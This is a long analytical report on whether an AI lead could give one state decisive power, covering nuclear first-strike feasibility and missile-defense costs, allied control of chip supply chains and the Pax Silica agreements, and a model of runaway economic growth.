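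Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which can move at night and hide in tunnels or under bridges. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and AI could search them much faster. An approximate location would be enough, because an attacker could bombard the whole area where a truck might be. The smaller that area, the fewer warheads the attack would take. Russia or China could respond cheaply by hanging netting over roads, building decoys or driving the trucks faster, none of which requires advanced AI.

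Pimpale's longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, assumes an attack without warning in peacetime, which would avoid many of these defenses. In peacetime, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and most of their submarines in port. The attacker would have to find only a handful of submarines at sea and hit everything else at known locations before anyone ordered a launch. Netting and decoys would not protect a truck still in its garrison. A country that feared such an attack could keep more trucks on the road and more submarines at sea, but this would be expensive and make accidents more likely.

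An attacker already knows where a rival's missile silos are. In 2021 the Federation of American Scientists and other groups revealed three new Chinese silo fields with room for up to 320 launchers. Destroying a silo takes almost a direct hit, and its missile can be launched within minutes, so the attacker mainly worries that the rival will fire as soon as it detects the attack. Pimpale thinks missiles fired from submarines near the rival's coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, while the rival's leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a launch. He adds that more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands and make the attacker's leaders more willing to strike.

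### Stopping the order to launch

The American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and mobile command posts. Winter-Levy thinks AI is most likely to threaten such systems through cyberattacks. But some command bunkers are about 700 meters underground and would survive a direct nuclear hit.

James Fearon, in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, recommends disconnecting nuclear command systems completely from outside networks. He says he has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run those systems, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among a country's five biggest problems in that case.

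Even a successful attack on communications might not prevent retaliation. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may order a nuclear response if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to trigger retaliation if the country's leaders appeared to be dead. A cyberattack might be more useful for delaying a launch, since a few extra minutes could decide whether missiles left their silos.

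### The price of an interceptor

Missile defense would have to stop any missiles that survived the first strike. Warheads travel at about 20 times the speed of sound and can take less than 30 minutes to arrive, often among decoys that are much cheaper than interceptors. According to Pimpale's longer study, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If it used all 44 against the 31 warheads left in the earlier example, firing twice at 13 of them, it would stop about 20 on average and let about 11 through, even without decoys.

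Pimpale expects AI to make defense much cheaper. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends on a weapon with what the other must spend to counter it. In his example, a rival's missile costs $1 million and the interceptor the leader needs to stop it costs $10 million, so the rival can always afford to add more missiles. If AI reduced the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the leader would spend 10 cents for each dollar the rival spent.

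| Price of one interceptor | Interceptors needed per missile | Leader's cost to stop a $1 million missile | Who spends less |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 | $10 million | Rival |
| $1 million | 1 | $1 million | Neither |
| $100,000 | 1 | $100,000 | Leader |
| $100,000 | 20 | $2 million | Rival |

Pimpale forecasts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, but the interceptor in his example becomes a hundred times cheaper. A tenfold reduction would only bring the two sides level, as the second row shows.

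His evidence comes from the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 percent. If AI made all of this free, the companies would still have 31 to 51 percent of their present costs. To cut their total costs a hundredfold, they would also have to cut production costs at least thirtyfold.

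Some of that saving is possible. Pimpale notes that a star tracker, which a satellite uses to measure its orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Much of the difference pays for research and testing, and mass production would spread that expense over many more units. A tenfold reduction in cost therefore seems plausible. A hundredfold reduction would probably also need much cheaper manufacturing, although Pimpale says his forecast does not depend on progress in robotics.

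As the last row of the table shows, a rival could regain the advantage if the leader had to use many interceptors for each missile. Decoys would increase the number needed, and so would the interceptors' orbits. In the longer study, Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in space, but most would be too far from any given launch to help because they would be circling the Earth. If the leader had to buy more than ten interceptors for each missile the rival added, the rival would again spend less.

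A rival could also avoid missile defenses. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that may be able to travel thousands of miles. Fearon points out that smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into well-guarded countries, and suggests that a desperate state could smuggle in small nuclear devices the same way and hide them in an enemy's cities. The leading state would then have to search its own territory for devices as well as watch for missiles.

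### How sure the leader would have to be

Without missile defense, an attacker would have to prevent a launch on warning, find the submarines, find the mobile launchers and destroy the silos. If it had a 95 percent chance of succeeding at each, and the chances were independent, it would have only an 81 percent chance of succeeding at all four. A good missile defense would make some failures tolerable, which is why Pimpale says the whole plan depends on it.

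The attacker could not rehearse any of this against the real target. Fearon contrasts a first strike with a national air traffic system, which is also very complex but runs every day, so its operators can learn from mistakes. Simulations of a first strike would depend on guesses about hidden weapons and secret procedures, and nobody could check whether a more capable AI had improved those guesses. Fearon also cites Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that some of the necessary calculations would be beyond any computer, though Winter-Levy is not sure he would make so strong a claim.

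Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president would have to trust the system enough to launch hundreds or thousands of warheads based on its findings. To deter that strike, the rival only has to leave the president unsure whether some of its weapons would survive.

Patell and Guest cite a forthcoming paper by Coates, which concludes that technical conditions make it unlikely that sole possession of powerful AI would give a state a decisive advantage. Pimpale's longer study assesses technical feasibility only qualitatively, because much of the information needed for a numerical assessment is secret. He shows that a disarming strike might become affordable, but not that a government would be confident enough to try one.

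The leader might not have to try it. Pimpale suggests that the leader could display its new forces openly and wait for the rival to give in. But the rival might doubt that the forces would work, or that the leader would risk using them. Winter-Levy says that the outcome of contests between nuclear powers usually depends less on which side has more weapons than on which is more willing to risk a nuclear war. A state threatened with subjection might be very willing to take that risk.

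### How the speed of AI progress matters

Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether the leading state can turn better AI into military advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to build the forces for a disarming strike. That is long enough for a rival to put out decoys and change its patrols, but not to replace its submarines. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that work on the first of the new American Columbia-class submarines formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031.

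In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old pace. Before the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first went to sea, sensors would already be about fifty years ahead of those planners would have expected it to face at retirement. Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration and say that nobody can yet project how much AI will speed up science, although evidence is growing that the effect will be substantial.

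The kind of progress matters as well as the speed. A rival would notice a leader filling the ocean with sensors or launching tens of thousands of interceptors, and could start to respond before these systems were ready, but it might not notice that the leader had become much better at interpreting the images and signals it already collected. Winter-Levy thinks the rival's weapons could then be vulnerable for a time without the rival knowing. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* contrasts hidden progress in AI with the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, which American and British aircraft detected by catching radioactive particles on paper filters.

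The leader's own institutions would slow it down too. Winter-Levy expects the leader's armed forces to take much longer to adopt a breakthrough than it took to make, especially when a mistake could lead to the destruction of the leader's cities.

A rival that feared it was losing its deterrent could raise its alert level much faster than it could build new weapons. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, expect frightened governments to consider letting more people order a launch, or building systems that fire automatically unless someone regularly stops them. A state could even threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defense could prevent. All these measures would make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

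If AI progress is gradual or visible, the doubts of Winter-Levy, Lalwani and Fearon seem more convincing than Pimpale's case, because rivals have many cheap ways to respond. Fast, hidden progress makes his case much more plausible. Even then, the leader would need its rivals to stay calm while it built its defenses, and they would have less and less reason to do so.

### What a nuclear arsenal would and would not protect

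Fearon uses North Korea to show how much protection a small nuclear arsenal can give. By Winter-Levy's figures, the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power, yet they cannot safely invade it and have had little success making it change its behavior. Fearon argues that before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it.

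Small arsenals are also the easiest to defeat. Winter-Levy mentions proposals to spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a missile defense that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. If AI made this defense ten times cheaper, it would cost less than $18 billion a year. The United States might then worry much less about North Korean missiles, though it would still have good reason to fear Russian ones. North Korea's shorter-range weapons could still reach South Korea.

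Even a secure nuclear arsenal deters only actions that its owner would plausibly risk destruction to prevent. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the survival of the United States. They think that if China won the AI race, the United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory but could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

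Nuclear weapons would protect a state's trade even less. A leader could refuse to sell a nuclear rival its AI or its chips, and the rival would be very unlikely to start a nuclear war over lost imports. Other cases are less clear. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "subnuclear superweapons", such as a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure while leaving its nuclear forces intact. The victim might treat such an attack as a threat to its survival. But a leader that applied pressure in smaller steps could take a lot from its rival without ever giving it a clear reason to retaliate. Winter-Levy replies that sanctions and cyberattacks have a poor record of making nuclear states give way on matters they care about.

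A nuclear-armed rival's allies would have more to fear than the rival itself. If the leading state could easily win a conventional war, the rival would have to either abandon an ally it had promised to defend or risk its own cities.

States with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally would be in the weakest position. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reviews research suggesting that nuclear threats against them often lack credibility, because a country that used the bomb could face sanctions, lasting hostility and moral objections from its own leaders. That would give them little protection from a state whose lead in AI let it defeat them with drones and cyberattacks. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. If their arsenals remained secure, the leading state would have reason to reassure the other nuclear states about their survival, but little military reason to offer non-nuclear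 states anything. Some non-nuclear states might try to build their own bombs, which Fearon thinks AGI could make easier.

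## Allied control of chip supply and the American effort to bring production home

American companies cannot make their best AI chips without suppliers in the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and none of these five places has nuclear weapons of its own. Premise 2 is that a leading state could replace such suppliers at a cost it would accept. Chips are a hard test of that premise because the machines that are supposed to replace foreign workers run on chips.

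### How an AI chip is made

American companies design nearly all the leading AI chips used outside China. Nvidia has the largest share of the market, and AMD, Google and Broadcom design competing chips. Their engineers use layout software mostly from two Californian companies, Synopsys and Cadence.

A factory then prints the design on a wafer, a disc of silicon coated with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist. A lithography machine projects the pattern onto the wafer, and the light hardens or softens the resist. The factory washes away the soft parts, etches the surface uncovered beneath them, and repeats the process for each layer.

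Printing finer patterns on a chip requires light of a shorter wavelength. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometers, which is good enough for older generations of chips. The best AI chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use 13.5 nanometers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Dylan, who interviewed former officials about ASML, estimates that it produces about 70 a year.

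Inside an EUV machine, a laser hits droplets of tin 50,000 times a second and heats them to about 220,000 degrees Celsius, so that they give off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to guide it with mirrors in a vacuum. Only the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, and another German company, Trumpf, makes the laser. ASML's subsidiary Cymer builds the light source in San Diego.

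Japanese companies supply about 90 percent of the world's photoresist and more than half of its silicon wafers. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other companies' designs, does most of the printing. It also packages the finished processors in Taiwan, mounting each one beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) so that data can move quickly between them. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, supply most of that memory.

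| Step | Main supplier | Approximate share | Nearest American alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | None |
| EUV mirrors | Zeiss (Germany) | 100% | None |
| Photoresist | Several Japanese companies | 90% | Small producers |
| Contract chipmaking, all types | TSMC (Taiwan) | 70% of revenue in mid-2025 | Intel |
| The most advanced chips | TSMC | 90% | Intel |
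| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | 80% in mid-2025 | Micron, with most of the rest |

Some of these suppliers could hurt the United States much faster than others. If Taiwan stopped shipping chips, work on new American data centers would stall within months. If ASML stopped shipping machines, existing factories would keep running, and the United States would feel the shortage only gradually, as it failed to add manufacturing capacity. ASML could do quicker damage by withdrawing the engineers it stations with its customers. Dylan notes that some of their skills, such as rewiring the part of the light source around its nozzle, come only from experience.

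### Did ASML give the Netherlands leverage?

In November 2022 the United States wanted the Netherlands to stop selling China some of ASML's DUV machines. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said her government was negotiating as a sovereign state, "because the Americans need us too".

Dylan chose these talks as a test because ASML is about as strong a chokepoint as a middle-sized country could control. If it gave the Dutch no leverage, weaker chokepoints would probably give other countries none. Dylan interviewed senior former officials from both governments who had taken part in the talks, then sorted their answers to questions such as whether the Netherlands would have acted on the same schedule without American pressure.

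| Date | United States | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts sales to China of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment | |
| January 2023 | Reaches an unpublished deal with the Dutch on DUV machines | Agrees to limit exports to China |
| June 2023 | | Requires licenses to export ASML's most advanced DUV machines |
| September 2023 | | Issues licenses that let ASML keep shipping through January 2024 |
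| October 2023 | Claims jurisdiction over some less advanced ASML machines | |
| January 2024 | | Revokes licenses for two models |
| September 2024 | | Requires its own licenses for the less advanced machines, which ends the American claim |
| December 2024 | Controls re-exports of ASML machines from third countries | |

The Dutch rule of June 2023 covered machines that align one layer of a chip over another to within 1.5 nanometers. The American rule that October added machines with an alignment error of up to 2.4 nanometers. US export law normally applies to a foreign product only if American parts make up more than a minimum share of its value, but the US government set that minimum at zero for these machines.

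Washington used the foreign direct product rule for the December 2024 controls. The rule extends US jurisdiction to foreign goods made with American technology or software. One former official called it a "pistol on the table", and Washington could have used it against ASML from the start.

The Dutch gave up valuable business. China bought 70 percent of ASML's DUV immersion machines in 2024, and the company spent €16 billion on suppliers that year, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the European Union. A former US official told Dylan that the Netherlands acted "because the United States was forcing them to".

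Some of the record does suggest that the Dutch had leverage. The United States restricted its own companies first, at some cost to the equipment maker Lam Research, and American officials publicly described this as a down payment on Dutch cooperation. The American restrictions also addressed a Dutch complaint that American equipment was helping Chinese factories do without EUV machines. ASML then had months to sell to China before the limits took full effect. It reportedly shipped 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November, and China's share of its sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023.

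Dylan thinks these gains were smaller than they look. Washington would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected to slow Chinese chipmaking. The delay followed a schedule the two governments had agreed on in advance. The extra licenses were outside that agreement, and the Dutch revoked them soon after American officials found out about the shipments.

No former US official in the study cited fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back the foreign direct product rule. ASML depends on the United States too heavily for a Dutch threat to be believable. It uses Cymer's light source and inspection tools from San Jose, has its largest research site outside Europe in Connecticut, and makes EUV machines under a license from the US Department of Energy.

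That license goes back to the 1990s. When Congress cut the department's funding for EUV research in 1996, Intel organized a group of companies to continue the work. The group kept out Nikon and Canon because of tensions with Japan, but let ASML in. ASML later bought the leading American lithography company, Silicon Valley Group, and became the only lithography company with access to the American patents. The United States therefore helped create the monopoly it now depends on and kept some control over it.

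The Netherlands clearly met only one of the three conditions for leverage that Dylan drew from these talks: the United States could not easily replace ASML's machines. Stopping EUV deliveries would have hurt the United States badly, but it would also have wrecked ASML's business.

Taiwan might be able to hurt the United States more than itself, because the American AI industry would lose an enormous amount without TSMC. But Taiwan would have trouble withstanding retaliation, because it relies on the United States for weapons and possibly for its defense against China. Japan, South Korea, Germany and the Netherlands also rely on American military protection. The leading state's military strength therefore helps it get chips even if it never threatens an ally with force.

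The interviews are limited evidence. Former officials may remember having more control than they did. The dispute was also about sales to China, which hardly justified a break with Washington. If the Dutch government thought the United States was threatening its independence, it might accept losses that it would never have accepted to keep ASML's Chinese customers.

### Why Washington held back

The United States waited a long time to use its strongest legal tool, which is odd if it had so little to fear from the Dutch. Some officials worried that foreign companies would respond by designing American parts out of their products, which would have weakened American leverage later. But the main reason Dylan heard for the delay was the alliance itself. President Biden had promised to repair America's alliances, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser who made the January 2023 deal, has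 said of allies that "you work with them rather than coerce them".

One former official called this an ideological commitment, citing "the hard-to-measure benefits to the alliance of maintaining voluntary cooperation". Several others said they should have pushed harder or moved faster.

This supports a weaker form of the cost explanation than Dutch control of ASML would suggest. Washington held back because it wanted many kinds of help from many allies and expected that coercing one would make the others less willing to help. A state with a decisive AI advantage might no longer want that help. If the restraint came from commitment to the allies themselves, it could last after the need ended, but only under leaders who shared that commitment.

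Later officials have been blunter. Bits&Chips, a Dutch trade publication, reports that the American export-control official Jeffrey Kessler threatened unilateral action if countries such as the Netherlands and Japan did not comply. In April 2026 members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would severely restrict China's access to advanced chipmaking equipment. Kroet (2026) reports in *US semiconductors bill risks harming ASML, Dutch trade minister says* that the minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, worries about the bill's reach beyond American borders and the harm it could do to ASML.

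The Dutch also have to worry about China. The governments probably kept the 2023 deal secret to avoid provoking Beijing, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an analysis from the Washington research center CSIS. Dylan suggests that the American claim of jurisdiction that October helped the Dutch government, which could tell China that it had no choice. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that coordinating on the MATCH Act could expose the Netherlands to retaliation, because it needs critical Chinese imports and EU members each enforce their own export controls.

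### An evening's notice

The United States needed two years of talks and rules to limit Dutch sales to China, but only a few hours to cut its allies off from two of the best American AI models. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received the directive that led it to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees.

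The directive did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company had seen only minor results from the technique and said other public models could produce them too. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models through a clear legal process, and said this order had not followed one.

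Britain's AI Security Institute had helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards before the model's release, but British users lost access along with everyone else. Contributing to the leader's technology does not give an ally any right to use it.

Two weeks later the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). The department lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30. Fox Business quotes the letter that ended them, which said that Anthropic no longer needed a license even for a "deemed export", the legal term for giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

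The order showed that the American government already had the legal power to cut off foreign users, and that a company would comply the same evening. It was not an attempt to coerce allies, since Washington made no public demand of any foreign government in return for lifting it. The damage was also limited, because Anthropic's other models stayed available. Still, a hospital or bank that had built its work around the model would have had no time to prepare, whereas American chip factories could have kept running for some time without new deliveries from ASML.

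### What Pax Silica promises

The main agreement between the United States and its chip suppliers is the Pax Silica Declaration of December 12, 2025 (full text in Australian Department of Industry, *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit*, 2025). Its signatories support cooperation on investment, reducing "excessive dependencies" and enforcing their separate policies to protect sensitive technology. They also say they "will endeavor" to give "trusted partners" access to the full range of AI technology.

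The Pax Silica Declaration does not define a trusted partner, penalize a government that cuts one off, or give members a vote on American export rules. The North Atlantic Treaty also let each member decide what action to take, but it specified the event that would oblige them to help. Nothing in the declaration would have stopped the June directive or given an ally grounds to complain about it.

Published accounts differ on who belongs to Pax Silica. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* counts the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates among the founders. The Australian government's page lists seven original signatories: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Government of the Netherlands (2026) announced that Sjoerdsma signed for the Netherlands in Washington on June 24, 2026, and the European Commission's *Commission signs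 Pax Silica declaration* (2026) confirmed the next day that the EU had signed too.

By August Pax Silica had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI. The two documents have added to the confusion. Estonia, for example, became an observer and signed a declaration on AI in June, according to the Estonian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026). Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, attended the founding summit only as a guest.

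The Netherlands and the EU joined while foreigners were still barred from using Fable 5, and while the dispute over the MATCH Act was unresolved, as Tom's Hardware noted. Sjoerdsma expected membership to strengthen the Dutch trading position and bring in more financing for AI. The Dutch may have thought they would have more influence inside the group than outside it. They also risked little by signing, since the declaration commits them to almost nothing too.

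Ten governments went further on November 15, 2026, when they met in San Francisco and proposed five working groups on subjects such as supply chains and technology security. The ten were the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). Neither the Netherlands nor the EU was among them. Washington had said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or the State Department had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). Even the full amount would be less than 2 percent of the Marshall Plan's $13 billion, before adjusting for inflation.

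The United States also wants compliance from countries that make no advanced chips. It has offered up to $50 million for a system that would check cargo manifests and customs declarations for suspicious shipments, starting in Panama. Panama's customs officers would still make the decisions under Panamanian law. In May 2026, the head of the Philippine agency responsible for a planned Pax Silica industrial zone said the Americans had asked for the zone to operate under US law and for diplomatic immunity for their staff. His government refused. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, denied seeking immunity and said he had only wanted legal certainty for investors.

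### Bringing production home

The United States has meanwhile tried to depend less on foreign suppliers. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in subsidies for building chip factories, plus a tax credit worth 25 percent of the investment, which Congress raised to 35 percent in 2025. The Trump administration turned subsidies for Intel into a government stake of about 10 percent and relied more heavily on tariffs.

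The exemptions in American tariffs show how much the country still relies on imported chips. In January 2026 President Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced AI chips but exempted those bound for American data centers. A tariff on those chips would mainly have made American AI more expensive, because no domestic factory could have supplied replacements.

In a trade deal with Taiwan that month, Washington used the threat of broader chip tariffs to attract factories. Taiwanese companies were to invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government was to guarantee another $250 billion in credit. In return, Washington lowered its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 percent. In February, the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs behind that rate, but chip tariffs rest on a different law.

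Under the deal, a Taiwanese company building an American factory can import chips equal to 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity without paying chip tariffs, and 1.5 times its capacity once the factory is finished. A company that planned to make 100,000 wafers a year in Arizona could bring in the equivalent of 250,000 a year during construction and 150,000 afterward. The allowance rewards companies for moving production, and it shrinks as the United States comes to need fewer imports.

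Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted to move 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called that impossible. Many Taiwanese see their chip industry as a "silicon shield" that gives other countries a reason to defend them. Their government restricts how advanced TSMC's foreign factories can be, and in late 2025 officials described a rule that would keep those factories two generations behind the ones in Taiwan. Taiwan has accepted a gradual loss of leverage in exchange for better trade terms, while trying to keep the most valuable part of the industry at home.

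TSMC plans to spend $165 billion in Arizona on six chip factories, two packaging plants and a research center. The first factory began volume production at the end of 2024, and in October 2025 it produced its first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips. Its processes arrive years after they do in Taiwan. (The "nanometers" in their names label generations and no longer measure any part of the chip.)

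| TSMC process | Volume production in Taiwan | Volume production in Arizona | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-nanometer | 2022 | End of 2024 | 2 to 3 years |
| 3-nanometer | End of 2022 | Second half of 2027 (planned) | Almost 5 years |
| 2-nanometer | End of 2025 | By about 2030 (planned) | About 4 years |

TSMC planned for its first two Arizona factories to make more than 600,000 wafers a year, compared with about 17 million for the whole company. Much of that total consists of older chips, so the comparison understates Arizona's importance. TSMC expects Arizona eventually to have about 30 percent of its capacity for 2-nanometer and more advanced chips. This would not supply the whole American market, but it might be enough for a government that had to reserve chips for a few essential projects.

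The extra expense of making chips in America seems bearable. Lisa Su, the head of AMD, said in 2025 that chips from TSMC's Arizona plant would cost her company between 5 and 20 percent more than those from Taiwan. AI companies have paid far larger premiums to get Nvidia's chips, so price alone is unlikely to keep production abroad.

Intel gives the United States a second route to producing advanced chips at home. It started making chips with 18A, its most advanced process, in Arizona in 2025, so American production with that process did not lag behind production abroad. But Intel has had trouble winning large outside customers, and it also uses ASML's machines.

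Packaging is a more immediate problem. The first Blackwell wafers from Arizona had to be packaged in Taiwan before they could work as AI chips, so a blockade of Taiwan would have made the Arizona factory much less useful. Intel already does advanced packaging in New Mexico. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a plant in Arizona and plans to start production in early 2028.

Micron is an American memory company, but it makes most of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) chips in Taiwan and Japan. It expects the first wafers from a new factory in Idaho in mid-2027. SK Hynix plans to package HBM in Indiana from 2028, using memory chips that it will still make in South Korea.

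American efforts to replace ASML have barely begun. Substrate, a San Francisco startup, announced in 2025 that it had raised $100 million for a lithography machine that uses X-rays from a particle accelerator. It wants to open its own chip factory by 2028 but has not yet shown that its machine can produce chips in volume. Another startup, xLight, is developing a more powerful EUV light source with up to $150 million from the Commerce Department. This would replace a part that already comes from California, and machines like ASML's would still need Dutch assembly and German mirrors.

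Dylan describes several other ways to print fine patterns. Analysts most often mention nanoimprint, which stamps the pattern onto the wafer. Canon has invested in it for years, but the stamps wear out too fast. If it worked, the United States might no longer need the Netherlands, but it would then depend on Japan.

### Which dependence would last longest

For practical purposes, the United States would stop depending on a foreign supplier once it could supply its leading AI projects for several years without that supplier, at a cost it accepted. By that standard, dependence on foreign packaging would probably end first, around 2028 to 2030, because packaging plants are cheaper and simpler than chip factories and American companies already know how to run them. Dependence on foreign memory could end around 2030 if Micron keeps to its schedule and makes enough of its HBM in the United States.

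Moving advanced fabrication to the United States will probably take until the early or middle 2030s. The factories will be built sooner, but TSMC's Arizona plants still rely on engineers and research in Taiwan. The US government could seize the plants in a crisis, but it would still need the engineers' willing help to solve the problems that come with each new generation of chips.

Japan's control over chipmaking materials might last longer still. No single material is as hard to copy as an EUV machine, but a chip factory uses hundreds of very pure chemicals and has to test any substitute for months before relying on it. Some of these materials also depend on minerals that China controls.

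EUV lithography would come last, probably in the late 2030s or later at the present pace. ASML started investing in EUV in the mid-1990s, and chips made with it reached ordinary customers only in 2019. An American project could go faster because its engineers would know that the approach works and would have Cymer's light source. They would still have to learn to make Zeiss's mirrors, which have hundreds of layers, each nanometers thick.

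AI could shorten these times considerably, but unevenly. Suppose a replacement for ASML's machine would take 12 years, six for research and design and six for building, testing and increasing production. If AI only made research and design ten times faster, the project would take 6.6 years. If it also doubled the speed of the other work, the project would take 3.6 years. Leicht's point about bottlenecks applies here, since even if research and design took no time, the project would still take six years unless the other work also sped up.

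AI already helps engineers design chips and find the causes of defects, and it could simulate mirrors or search for new photoresists. It could help less with the manual skills of technicians at ASML and Zeiss, at least until robots can do such delicate work or AI can teach it to new staff.

An American replacement for ASML's machines would also have to keep up with ASML's improvements. ASML could use AI to make those improvements faster. The United States could try to slow ASML down by withholding its best models, but that would hold back the company it relied on for its own chips. Until it had a replacement, it would have good reason to make sure the Dutch got access to American AI.

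Growing demand could also cancel out some of the progress. If American factories made 10 of the 100 units of AI chips the country used, and both output and demand then quadrupled, the country would import 360 units instead of 90. It would still import 90 percent of its chips, and a cutoff would stop four times as much new computing power from arriving.

But a supplier's leverage might end before anyone had replaced its factory. A state with millions of AI chips in its data centers could keep using them for years after new deliveries stopped. If those chips were enough to give it a decisive AI advantage, it could work on domestic replacements while they still ran. ASML's monopoly would then protect the Netherlands only while the United States needed more chips than it had.

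## Whether the leading economy could outgrow the rest of the world and keep its lead

With enough chips, a leader could ignore its foreign suppliers for a few years, but premise 5 requires its lead to last. Economic growth might make it last. Tom Davidson of Forethought argued in August 2025 that the country leading in AI might grow until it produced more than 99 percent of the world's output. It would then have a decisive advantage without having attacked anyone or broken any international norm.

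### Growth that speeds up with size

Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, and if both doubled every 30 years, it would still be eight times as large a century from now. Davidson expects this to change with AGI that can also do physical work. A country could then use AGI and robots to turn extra income quickly into extra workers, which it cannot do today, and those workers would produce the income to pay for more. Its growth rate would rise as its economy grew. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

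He illustrates the idea with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t). Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is the number of years that have passed, and k sets how strongly size affects growth. Under this equation, an economy always grows at the rate kY, so one twice as large grows at twice the rate.

Suppose the leader starts with an output of 60, the rest of the world starts with 40, and k is 0.0005. After 20 years the leader produces 60/(1 − 0.6) = 150 and the rest of the world produces 40/(1 − 0.4) = 67, so the leader's share has risen from 60 to 69 percent.

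| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Others' output | Others' growth rate | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 3% | 40 | 2% | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 7.5% | 67 | 3.3% | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 30% | 100 | 5% | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 300% | 118 | 5.9% | 98% |

The equation gives infinite output a few months after year 33, so it can describe only part of the path. Most of the divergence comes late. Davidson estimates that a leader could reach an overwhelming share only if output eventually doubled every couple of years, and in this example the leader is growing almost that fast by year 30. He thinks factories and AI systems could one day double in weeks, but expects that soon after AGI, physical capital will take about a year to double.

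### Why the leader would need half of the world's output

The equation treats each country as a closed economy. Countries that trade freely grow more like a single large economy, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of each member. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If all other countries traded with one another but not with the United States, its share would fall from 25 percent to 10 percent in 20 years under the same equation. Davidson concludes that a leader would need more than half of world output before this kind of growth worked in its favor.

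He thinks AI could take the United States past that point. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73 percent. The share itself could not rise eightfold, since it would come to 200 percent.

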